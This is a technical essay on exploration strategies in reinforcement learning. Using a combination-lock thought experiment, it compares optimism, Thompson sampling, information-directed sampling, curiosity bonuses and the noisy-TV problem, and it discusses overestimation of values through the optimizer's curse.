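An optimistic agent considers every hypothesis that its data have not ruled out, acts on the most favourable one, and drops it if it fails. At the lock, each untested string could yield a reward of 1 per step after a delay of 20 steps, while the lever gives 0.5. The agent prefers the string whenever its effective horizon is longer than about 30 steps. Its choice is the same whether the string's prior is one in two million or 10^(−100), as long as the agent considers that hypothesis at all. Unless one of the strings worked, the agent would try about 50,000 of them in a million steps and hardly ever use the lever.

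Optimism also makes an agent extremely vulnerable to Pascal's mugging if payoffs have no cap. The agent always acts on the hypothesis that predicts the largest payoff, however improbable it is, and if there is no largest payoff, the rule does not select any action.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are the best-known form of optimism for slot machines. They add a bonus to each option's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that option more often. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a common version inside a planning program. Its bonus is C√(log T/Tₐ), where T is the total number of trials, Tₐ is the number of trials of that option and C is usually √2. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries everything at least once. If it treated the strings as a million separate slot machines with noisy payouts, it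 would try each useless string roughly 150 times before spending most of its trials on the lever. An agent that knows one failure is conclusive can skip the repeats, but it still has to try each string once.

UCRL applies the same idea to environments with states. It keeps all the models that are statistically compatible with the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) reports a regret bound for UCRL in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Even if the lock could be reset, so that the bound applied, each partly entered string would count as a separate state, giving about a million states. The bound for a million steps would then exceed a billion units, far more than the agent could lose.

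Some optimistic agents do take the prior into account. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2009) proposes BOSS ("best of sampled set"), an algorithm that draws K models from the posterior and merges them into one imaginary environment. In each state of this environment, the agent can choose which of the K models applies. BOSS follows the best policy for this environment and draws new models once it has tried some action in some state a set number of times.

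If a single string has a one-in-a-million chance of working and every other string is known to be useless, BOSS with 20 draws has a one-in-50,000 chance of drawing the hypothesis that it works. But when half the prior probability is on locks, at least one of the 20 draws is almost certain to be a lock, and BOSS will test it. Even after 95 per cent of the strings have failed, a new set of draws contains a lock about two times in three.

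The proof that BOSS learns efficiently shows why it can do so even if it misses very improbable models. At least one of the models it draws must be as favourable as the true environment. If such models have a combined posterior probability of at least 0.5 per cent, about 1,060 draws have a 99.5 per cent chance of including one. If their combined probability is lower, the true environment, which is one of them, also has a probability below 0.5 per cent. The total chance of failure is therefore at most 1 per cent. This argument assumes that the agent's prior accurately describes how likely each environment is.

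*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests BOSS on a task where optimism does badly. The agent starts in the corner of a 4-by-4 cave with a monster, the Wumpus, in one of the other 15 squares. The agent has one arrow, gets a reward of 1 for killing the Wumpus and loses 0.01 on every other step. It can smell the Wumpus from an adjacent square and feel a breeze next to a pit, but walking into the Wumpus or a pit is fatal.

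BOSS turned and fired immediately because one of the models it sampled placed the Wumpus in the line of fire, and it acted as if that model were true. Only three of the 15 squares lie along that line, so the shot hits about one time in five. BOSS scored 0.183 per episode, compared with 0.266 for an agent that planned with the average of all models and did no deliberate exploring. An optimistic agent has no reason to look for the Wumpus first, because the model it acts on already specifies where the Wumpus is.

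The best agent in this experiment, with a score of 0.508, received a bonus for actions whose effects it was uncertain about. The bonus is a constant β times the spread of the agent's beliefs about those effects, so it depends on the square root of an improbable hypothesis's probability, which shrinks much more slowly than the probability itself. For the last key of a string on the lock, the bonus is about β/1,024. At β = 0.24, the value that worked best in the cave, that is 0.0002 units, so the agent stays at the lever. But the proof that this method learns efficiently requires a β of at least 20 million at the lock. The bonus is then more than 19,000 units, and the agent would give up ten units per test to get it.

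### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike et al., 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for simple bandit problems in 1933.

At the lock, half of the first draws are "no string works", and the agent pulls the lever. In the other half, the hypothesis drawn is that a particular string works, and the agent enters that string. A string that would multiply the reward by 10^1,000 is no more likely to be drawn than an equally probable one that would double it, so a mugger gains nothing by raising an offer that is already attractive. A hypothesis with a probability of 10^(−301) will practically never be drawn, however large the promised payoff.

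The drawback is that the agent tests strings even when no test is worthwhile. After k failures, the share of draws that name a string is (N − k)/(2N − k), where N is 2^20. This share falls very slowly if no string works:

| Share of draws that name a string | Strings tested so far | Draws so far, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 524,000 | 1.25 million |
| 10% | 932,000 | 3.2 million |
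| 1% | 1.04 million | 5.9 million |

The reward lost depends on how often the agent draws. If it draws every 20 steps, it draws 50,000 times in a million steps and enters a string after almost half of those draws. It loses about 250,000 of the 500,000 units the lever would have brought and has a 1.2 per cent chance of finding a working string. If it draws once per effective horizon, as Leike and colleagues recommend, it enters at most one string in a million steps and loses ten units.

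An agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would return to the lever half the time, so after pressing one key it would have less than a one-in-500,000 chance of pressing 19 more in a row. Asmuth and colleagues call this behaviour "thrashing", and add that drawing too rarely slows learning because the agent does not use what it has learned until the next draw.

Thompson sampling can also be too slow to make a good bet. In an earlier example, entering a string with a one-in-12,000 chance of doubling the reward meant giving up ten units for an expected return of about 42. A Bayes-optimal agent enters the string immediately, while an agent using Thompson sampling takes about 12,000 draws on average to try it.

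Leike and colleagues give an example that resembles the lock. One slot machine always pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of n others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 1,000 other machines, a sure payout of 0.9995 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the sure payout and earns half a unit less than a perfectly informed agent. Thompson sampling earns about 500 units less, because under every hypothesis it can draw, one of the other machines pays more than the safe one, so it never plays the safe one.

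The result depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Leike and colleagues point out that the class of environments may include the average of all its members. A designer can then give this average nearly all the prior weight, and that weight will not change with experience because the average makes the same predictions as the full mixture. The best policy for the average is the Bayes-optimal one, so an agent using Thompson sampling would follow it almost all the time.

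In another example from Leike and colleagues, a path to a higher reward may open at some unknown time. A failed test shows only that the path has not opened yet, so the agent tests it infinitely often. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall still approaches zero, because the tests become rarer. But each test loses at least a fixed amount of discounted reward, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

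### Weighing a test by what it teaches

Suppose a card on the machine shows the working string, if there is one, and reading it takes 20 steps. The card is well worth reading, since the agent gives up ten units for an even chance of gaining almost 500,000. But an agent using Thompson sampling will never read it. In each environment it draws, it already knows whether a string works and which one, so it would learn nothing from the card. Optimistic agents ignore the card for the same reason.

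Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, designed a rule that can handle such cases. At each step, the agent estimates two quantities for every action. One is the expected regret, how much less the action should earn than the best action would. The other is how much the result should reduce its uncertainty about which action is best, measured in bits. It then chooses its action at random, with the probabilities that minimise

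(expected regret)² / expected information gain.

In the lock example, the agent starts with 11 bits of uncertainty about which option is best. Reading the card removes all of it, while entering a single string removes about 0.00001 bits on average and loses about as much reward as reading the card. The agent therefore reads the card long before it considers entering random strings. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, it does not try to learn what the keys are made of.

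To see what the rule does without a card, suppose each trial takes 20 steps and the right string pays V units whenever the agent enters it, instead of changing the lever for good. Twenty pulls of the lever pay ten units. Let s be the probability that some string works. The expected regret is s(V − 10) for using the lever and about 10 + s(V − 10) for testing a string, and only the test gives information. Minimising the ratio gives

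probability of testing = s(V − 10)/10, up to a maximum of 1.

When s is one half, an agent using information-directed sampling tests a string 5 per cent of the time at V = 11, half the time at V = 20, and always at V = 30 or more. Thompson sampling would test half the time in all three cases. Information-directed sampling is therefore better when the possible gain is small, but it lacks Thompson sampling's protection against inflated promises. For example, if V is 10^1,000 and s is 10^(−301), the agent tests on every trial.

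The formula does not include the horizon, so the agent runs the same tests whether it has a thousand steps left or a billion. Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that such methods are not designed for problems where time preference matters, though they believe theirs could be extended. They report that their method did better than UCB and Thompson sampling in simulations of several standard bandit problems, none of which involved searching among a million nearly worthless options.

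Russo and Van Roy have also worked on satisficing, in which the agent looks for an action whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best, rather than for the best action itself. Suppose there are unlimited slot machines with average payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A search for the best machine would never end, but if anything above 0.95 is good enough, the agent needs about 20 machines on average.

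In the lock example, the lever's reward is within 0.5 per step of the best possible under every hypothesis. An agent with a tolerance of 0.5 never presses a key, while one with a tolerance of 0.4 tests strings as before. The designer therefore has to choose a tolerance that suits the horizon and the probability of success, and that choice settles most of what the full Bayesian calculation would have determined.

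### BayesExp and Inq

Some agents explore to learn about their environment, whether or not the knowledge is likely to bring reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates how much information it could expect to gain over one effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon gathering information. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and repeats the calculation. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

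A million steps at the lock's keys would test about 50,000 strings and yield about half a bit of information on average. If the threshold has fallen to 0.4 bits, BayesExp starts testing. Each failure makes the remaining strings more probable, so the expected gain from the next million steps rises towards one bit, and the agent continues for about 21 million steps unless a string works. BayesExp would do the same if the right string only changed the colour of a light. Thompson sampling would ignore such a string because, as Leike and colleagues note, it explores only by following policies that are optimal in some environment.

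*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, an "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, including ones it could have started a few steps ago. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from the whole expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is one in 8,400 for a 20-step expedition.

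Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, because an agent that often committed to long expeditions would keep falling far short of the best possible reward. With the settings Cohen and colleagues used, Inq's total chance of exploring at any step of the lock example is below 5 per cent, so the chance of 20 exploratory actions in a row is less than one in 10^26. Inq meets the strong standard of asymptotic optimality, but it would almost certainly not finish entering a single string in the lifetime of a real machine.

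The table compares what affects each agent's decision to test a string.

| Rule | Probability that the string works | Size of the payoff | Reward lost by testing | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | No | No | No | No |
| Optimism (UCB, UCRL) | Only whether the data rule it out | Yes | Only as it would be if the string worked | No |
| BOSS | Yes, through its draws | Yes | Only as it would be if the string worked | No |
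| Thompson sampling | Yes, in proportion | Only whether it beats the lever | Only as it would be if the string worked | No |
| Information-directed sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the current trial | Yes, about which action is best |
| Satisficing | Yes | Only whether it exceeds the tolerance | Only through the tolerance | No, in its simplest form |
| BayesExp, when exploring | Yes, through information | No | No | Yes, about anything |
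| Inq, when exploring | Yes, through information | No | Only through the limit on long expeditions | Yes, about anything |
| Bayes-optimal agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it can raise later reward |

### The grid-world experiments of 2017

John Aslanides ran the first experiments comparing many of these agents for his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), and published some of them with Leike and Hutter. The agents searched a 10-by-10 maze for a single dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 units with probability 0.75 on each step an agent spent there. An agent lost one unit each time it moved across an empty square. The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per decision, and most results are averages over 50 runs of 200 steps.

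Three of the agents sought knowledge instead of reward. The Kullback-Leibler agent, named after a measure of how much beliefs have changed, received utility for reducing its uncertainty about the environment, much as BayesExp does when it explores. The Shannon and Square agents received utility for observations they had considered improbable. In an environment without randomness, the agent always learns something from an improbable observation, but in a noisy one it may learn nothing.

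Aslanides showed the difference by placing a source of random observations next to the starting square. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there and watched it for the rest of the run. The Kullback-Leibler agent explored the maze normally, because watching noise did not change its beliefs.

The dispenser had a similar effect because it paid out at random. When the agents knew the layout of the maze and were uncertain only about the dispenser's location, finding it removed all their uncertainty. The Shannon and Square agents then stayed at the dispenser, the only remaining source of surprise, and had visited about 66 per cent of the maze by the end. The Kullback-Leibler agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and visited 77 per cent. When the agents had to learn about each square separately, the Kullback-Leibler agent visited 98.8 per cent, the Square agent 86.9 per cent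 and the Shannon agent 72.7 per cent.

Aslanides suggests that the Shannon agent did worst because it was "chasing vanishing probabilities". After v visits to an empty square, it assigned a probability p of at most 1/(v + 2) to finding a dispenser there, but the utility of such a surprise grew without limit as p fell. Because that utility is only log(1/p), its expected value, p × log(1/p), still approaches zero, unlike in Pascal's mugging. An exact planner would therefore eventually stop seeking out the square. But the approximate planner needed the largest possible utility as an input, and the utility had no maximum.

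Thompson sampling did poorly, never finding the dispenser within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs. It drew a location, walked there and waited until the next draw, although four steps without a payout are enough to be more than 99 per cent sure that a square is empty. If the drawn location was beyond the planning horizon, the agent did nothing useful. Aslanides and colleagues report that the gap to the Bayesian agent narrowed when both had the same computing time per action and planned ten steps ahead. A learner that explored at random with ε = 0.05 did worse still, and its average reward was negative even after 200 steps.

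Another agent acted on the simplest hypothesis that its observations had not strictly ruled out. When the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent found it faster than the Bayesian agent, because it checked nearby squares first and the dispenser was fairly close. When the dispenser gave a reward only 75 per cent of the time, the agent went to the first square on its list and stayed there for the whole run. By the end, the probability that this square held the dispenser was around 10^(−120), but not zero. A rule that keeps every hypothesis until the data make it impossible can therefore pursue an improbable one indefinitely in a noisy environment.

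These experiments tested rough approximations of the agents, and the approximation can matter a lot. For example, the Shannon and Square agents collected more reward than the Bayesian agent, even though they weren't seeking reward and all three had the same prior. A true Bayes-optimal agent should do at least as well as the other two on average in environments drawn from its prior. Aslanides saw much the same result after giving the Bayesian agent's planner more than three times as many simulated futures, and did not explain it. The thesis and the published paper also give conflicting results on whether the Bayesian agent earned more or less when it had to learn about every square separately.

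Cohen and colleagues later tested Inq with the same software. It performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10-by-10 maze. In a 20-by-20 maze, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, which more often sampled locations beyond its planning range. They note that good exploration in a maze just means visiting new squares. Inq can do that one short expedition at a time because it learns something from each new square. At the lock, however, an agent learns nothing from pressing 19 correct keys until it presses the last one.

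## Do curiosity-driven learners waste effort on things that cannot pay?

In many video games, rewards are almost as hard to find by chance as the working string on the lock. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through chambers to collect keys and other items while avoiding enemies and traps. Random actions bring a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). A learner that improves only by repeating whatever earned a reward has almost nothing to learn from before it finds its first one.

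Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for novelty, surprise or information. The learner then maximises

total reward = task reward + β × bonus,

where β sets how much the bonus counts. An unfamiliar room now brings reward as soon as the learner enters it, long before the learner finds anything that scores points. Most of the well-known experiments with these bonuses date from 2016 to 2021. Later methods have beaten many of their scores, but researchers are still trying to fix the failures they uncovered.

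### How the bonus measures novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the learner has been in a situation before. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, a common choice is

bonus = 1/√n(s).

A count-based learner earns a bonus of 1 for its first visit to a state and 0.1 for its hundredth. Counting fails when the learner sees images, because almost no image appears twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with an estimate from a model of how probable each image is. If seeing an image once more barely changes its probability under the model, the image is treated as familiar. A learner with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a record at the time.

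Other learners train a model f to predict what will happen next, and collect its error as a bonus:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, and φ condenses the next observation into a shorter list of numbers. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners on this bonus alone in 54 environments. The best version scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, every broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, so a learner that seeks surprise also scores points. In a few games, including Atlantis, curious learners did worse than random play.

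Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus, RND, that does not require predicting the future. A neural network f with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that list:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The second network makes small errors on images similar to those it has trained on and larger errors on new ones. Since f always gives the same output for the same image, random events do not make its output harder to learn.

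A fourth bonus is information gain, the change in beliefs that the Kullback-Leibler agent of the previous section sought. If θ describes the environment, and h and h′ are the learner's histories before and after an observation, the formula is

bonus = ∫ p(θ|h′) log [p(θ|h′)/p(θ|h)] dθ.

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how to plan optimally for information gain, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. They also found that the expected total information gain can be infinite, even with discounting. In their example, new slot machines with more and more possible outcomes become available so quickly that the information to be gained grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Maximizing unbounded information gain therefore has the same mathematical problem as maximizing unbounded utility.

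### A curious learner at the lock

Suppose the machine in the lock example displays the keys pressed so far, so that each partly entered string is a separate state. A learner with a count bonus and β = 1 passes through 20 new states when it enters its first string. It earns a bonus of 20 units and gives up ten units from the lever. Later strings earn less because they share their opening keys with earlier ones. If the learner always picks the least familiar route, it enters about 8,000 strings before the bonus for another string falls below ten units. By then it has lost about 80,000 units of task reward. With β = 0.4, the learner never starts, because the first string would earn a bonus of only eight units, less than the ten from the lever.

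This calculation includes neither the probability that a string works nor the payoff. The learner would enter the same 8,000 strings if it were certain that the keys did nothing useful. An agent that tests long-shot hypotheses may give up just as much reward, but only because it assigns some probability to a string working. Raising the promised payoff therefore doesn't affect a curious learner until it has experienced that payoff, whereas changing what the keys display can affect it a lot. Without the display, every key press looks the same and the count bonus soon disappears.

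A learner rewarded for prediction error would probably lose interest in the keys much sooner. After a few hundred presses, its model should correctly predict that the next key will simply appear on the display, even in strings it has never entered.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a random picture each time the learner presses a remote control. At first the learner's model predicts both the corridors and the pictures badly, so both earn a large bonus. With practice the model learns what the corridors look like, and walking through them earns less and less. But it cannot learn which picture will come next, because nothing the learner has observed determines it. The error from pressing the remote stays high, and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so the learner keeps pressing it.

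A similar addition to the lock would keep a learner there indefinitely. Suppose each key press turns each of four lights on or off at random, and the lights predict nothing. The best prediction for each light is one half, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 per light, or 1 in total. With β = 1, every press earns twice as much as a pull of the lever, even after a million presses. Over a million steps, the learner would give up 500,000 units from the lever.

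This worry dates from the beginning of research on artificial curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding a learner whenever its model's predictions were wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he noted that such a learner would concentrate on the random parts of its environment, which nobody could predict. He proposed rewarding improvements in the model's reliability instead. In an artificial world of 100 states with some random responses, this learner reduced its errors on the predictable responses up to ten times faster than random search did. His later essay, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), gives the example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise, which is endlessly unpredictable but uninteresting.

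Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their large-scale study. Their learner started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a single reward for reaching the room farthest away. It never found the goal without a bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time when given a prediction-error bonus. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some learners eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training. The television could therefore delay a learner without trapping it permanently, at least when there was also a task reward to find.

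Noise can hold a learner's attention even without a television in the environment. In the tests for *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the game sometimes repeated the learner's previous action at random, so a learner near a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The learner with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for a learner with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND. But in the game Venture, the prediction-error bonus raised the average from 0 to 1,712.

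Once the RND learner had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to survive and were therefore rare in the learner's experience.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in randomly generated 3D mazes, where the standard controls include a gun. A learner with a prediction-error bonus fired until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways its model could not predict. With no task reward, it covered an area of 72 grid cells, while a learner with no bonus covered 191. Without the gun, the curious learner still covered only 87 cells and tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the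 view a lot.

Savinov and colleagues proposed giving a bonus only for observations that take more than a few steps to reach from everything the learner remembers from the current episode. A new channel is always one step away from the old one, so it gets no bonus. Their learner covered 475 cells. In a maze task with very rare rewards, it scored 24.7, against 11.2 with the prediction-error bonus and 8.6 with no bonus. They then filled a quarter of the learner's view with random images. Depending on the type of image, scores fell to between 7.4 and 13.8 with their method, 3.8 and 6.0 with the prediction-error bonus, and 6.1 and 8.7 with no bonus. With this noise, the prediction-error bonus did worse than no bonus, and even the method designed to resist noise scored much lower than before.

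### Frontiers that learners abandon

A learner can also use up the novelty bonuses on the path to a place it has not finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*, and give the example of a learner that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses on the way, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the learner has already used up those on the path to it, and its neural network has probably forgotten the way.

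*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a related problem called derailment. A learner trying to return to a promising place usually still takes some random actions, which may throw it off a long path. If one action in 100 is random and any random action ruins the attempt, the learner completes a path of 500 actions less than 1 per cent of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the return easier, but according to the paper, the learner then explores very little once it arrives.

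Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each game image to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey and treats images that look the same once shrunk as one place. It then repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there without any random actions, explores at random, and adds any new places it finds. A second phase trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably when the game includes randomness.

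Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods based on intrinsic reward. When given information such as the character's position and room number, it averaged over 650,000. This version also averaged almost 60,000 on Pitfall, where no curiosity-driven learner had scored above zero without a human demonstration. The comparison favours Go-Explore somewhat, because it could reset the game to any saved position during training. Its archive would not help with a lock that has no display, because every key sequence would leave the same image and the learner would be back to pressing keys at random.

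### How much do bonuses help?

Papers that introduced new bonuses often changed the learning algorithm or the amount of training at the same time. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues instead trained one standard agent, Rainbow, on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each and changed only how it explored.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two count-based bonuses each averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions. On six other games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, the agent without a bonus did about as well as any agent with one, and on Gravitar it did much better. Across all 60 games, bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. Tuning the bonuses on easier games did not change this, and extending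 training to a billion frames did not help on the hard ones.

The study tested the bonuses alone, and an earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges leaving out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original scores. Even so, the result fits what one would expect from the lock. Where random actions already find rewards, a novelty bonus mainly draws the learner away from those rewards.

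Later bonuses did better on the hard games. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports better-than-human scores on all eight games in its hard-exploration set. Its tests did not randomly repeat the player's actions, which was the noise that had trapped the earlier learner in a doorway. The scores also don't show whether a bonus is worth having in the many games that are easy to explore.

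Some payoffs require a learner to give up smaller rewards first, and novelty helps little with these. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys instead of opening easier doors that give points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their RND learner got too small a bonus for saving keys and found the solution only rarely, by chance.

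### Rewarding progress instead of error

One way to avoid the noisy-TV problem is to estimate how much of the prediction error is due to noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) does this with a model that predicts both the next observation and the size of its unavoidable error. With the four lights on the lock, the model would learn to predict an error of 1, and the bonus would fall to zero.

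Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses

bonus = expected log error before the model's last update − log error now.

A second network estimates the model's error before an update from a record of past errors. For random lights, the error is the same before and after the update, so the average bonus is zero. For a corridor that the model is starting to predict, the error falls and the learner earns a bonus until there is nothing left to learn. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

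The first comparison of the methods used pairs of images, some with a predictable second image and some with a random one. LPM's bonus for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method took about 400, and until then its bonuses for the two kinds differed, which would have drawn a learner towards the random pairs.

Another test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each learner visited. In a noisy version, the learner had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

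| Bonus | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error, using features the learner can control | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

The prediction-error learner's drop from 91 to 13 per cent illustrates the noisy-TV problem. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but LPM also explored less than several other methods without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation across its five runs.

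In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 when one wall showed random noise and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. Another method did slightly better in the maze without noise. Adding the same kind of photographs to Atari games changed LPM's scores by less than 5 per cent, while the method that had done best on Space Invaders without them lost its entire score. LPM began to score in Montezuma's Revenge after about 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

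A learner rewarded for progress is not drawn to noise, but it can still be drawn to useless knowledge. If the television played a long film in a fixed order, the learner could keep watching until its model had memorised the film. A Bayes-optimal agent would ignore the film from the start, because no scene helps it find the way out.

### Curiosity in the training of language models

When developers train language models to solve mathematical problems, they often reward only a correct final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that a model must then come across rare, coherent chains of many steps before it can learn much. Developers have adapted curiosity bonuses to help models find these chains, but here the counterpart of the noisy TV is text the model itself writes.

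*CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, measured as the average negative log-probability of their words. If the model gives each word of a sensible answer a probability of one half, the bonus before scaling is about 0.7. If it gives each word of a nonsense answer a probability of one in 1,000, the bonus is about 6.9. *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward because an unlimited bonus could teach the model to produce improbable answers of poor quality. If a correct answer earns 1 and the fraction is a quarter, the bonus can add at most 0.25. If a wrong answer earns 0, the bonus adds nothing, however improbable the answer is.

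*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead gives extra credit at points where the model was uncertain how to continue. It caps this bonus. It also treats the uncertainty as a fixed number during training, so the model cannot earn more credit directly by becoming less certain. The paper reports substantial improvements in reasoning, even when the model gets many attempts at each problem.

A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds the novelty bonus after this comparison. Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answer is 0.75 above the average. If each wrong answer received a bonus of 0.4 before the comparison, the average would rise to 0.55, and the correct answer would be only 0.45 above it. Adding the bonus afterward keeps the full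 0.75. A bonus of 0.4 would still be too large, because it would lift each wrong answer from 0.25 below the average to 0.15 above it, and training would then encourage the model to repeat answers that were wrong but new.

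## Do learned values and models send agents after payoffs that do not exist?

A learner that gets no bonus for novelty can still pursue worthless actions if it overestimates their reward. This happens even when its errors average to zero, because it picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose an agent has tried each of 1,000 options once, and all of them are worth nothing. Each estimate is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. About half the estimates are too low, but the highest is about 3.2 on average, according to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. An agent that trusts its estimates will choose the option with the highest estimate and expect a payoff of about 3.2, even though the option is worth nothing. With 2^20 options, as many as there are strings in the lock example, the highest estimate is about 4.9 on average.

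Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated that the best of three worthless options appears to be worth 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. It falls to 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, according to their 2007 correction of the original figures.

The proof is short, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so

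estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of B − value of B.

The choice of B does not depend on the noise, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side must average at least zero.

An agent can overestimate a payoff even when it has only one option, if it acts only on favorable measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that does harm of size e, measured with noise of the same size. If the agent adopts the change only when it appears to help, the measurements that lead to adoption overstate its effect by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change appears to bring a gain of about 0.53e.

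Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior. Suppose each of the 1,000 options independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being worth 3 and is worth nothing otherwise. An estimate of 3.2 is about 164 times as likely for an option worth 3 as for a worthless one, so an option with that estimate has a 14 per cent chance of being worth 3 and an expected value of 0.42. An agent with the right prior is not disappointed on average. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get these probabilities.

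When all the options have the same prior and the same noise, this correction lowers the top estimates without changing their order. It can still change the agent's choice when the agent compares the top option with something it knows well, such as a lever that gives a reward of 0.5. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates choosing the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the best correction depends on the decision maker's aim.

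### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a widely used method that learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all the actions a′ available there. The maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high, and the update passes part of that error back to the earlier state.

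In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated how large the effect can be. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overestimates the value by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.066. The next update starts from the inflated value, so errors can accumulate. If the same error recurred at every step, the total overestimate would approach 0.066/(1 − γ), or 6.6.

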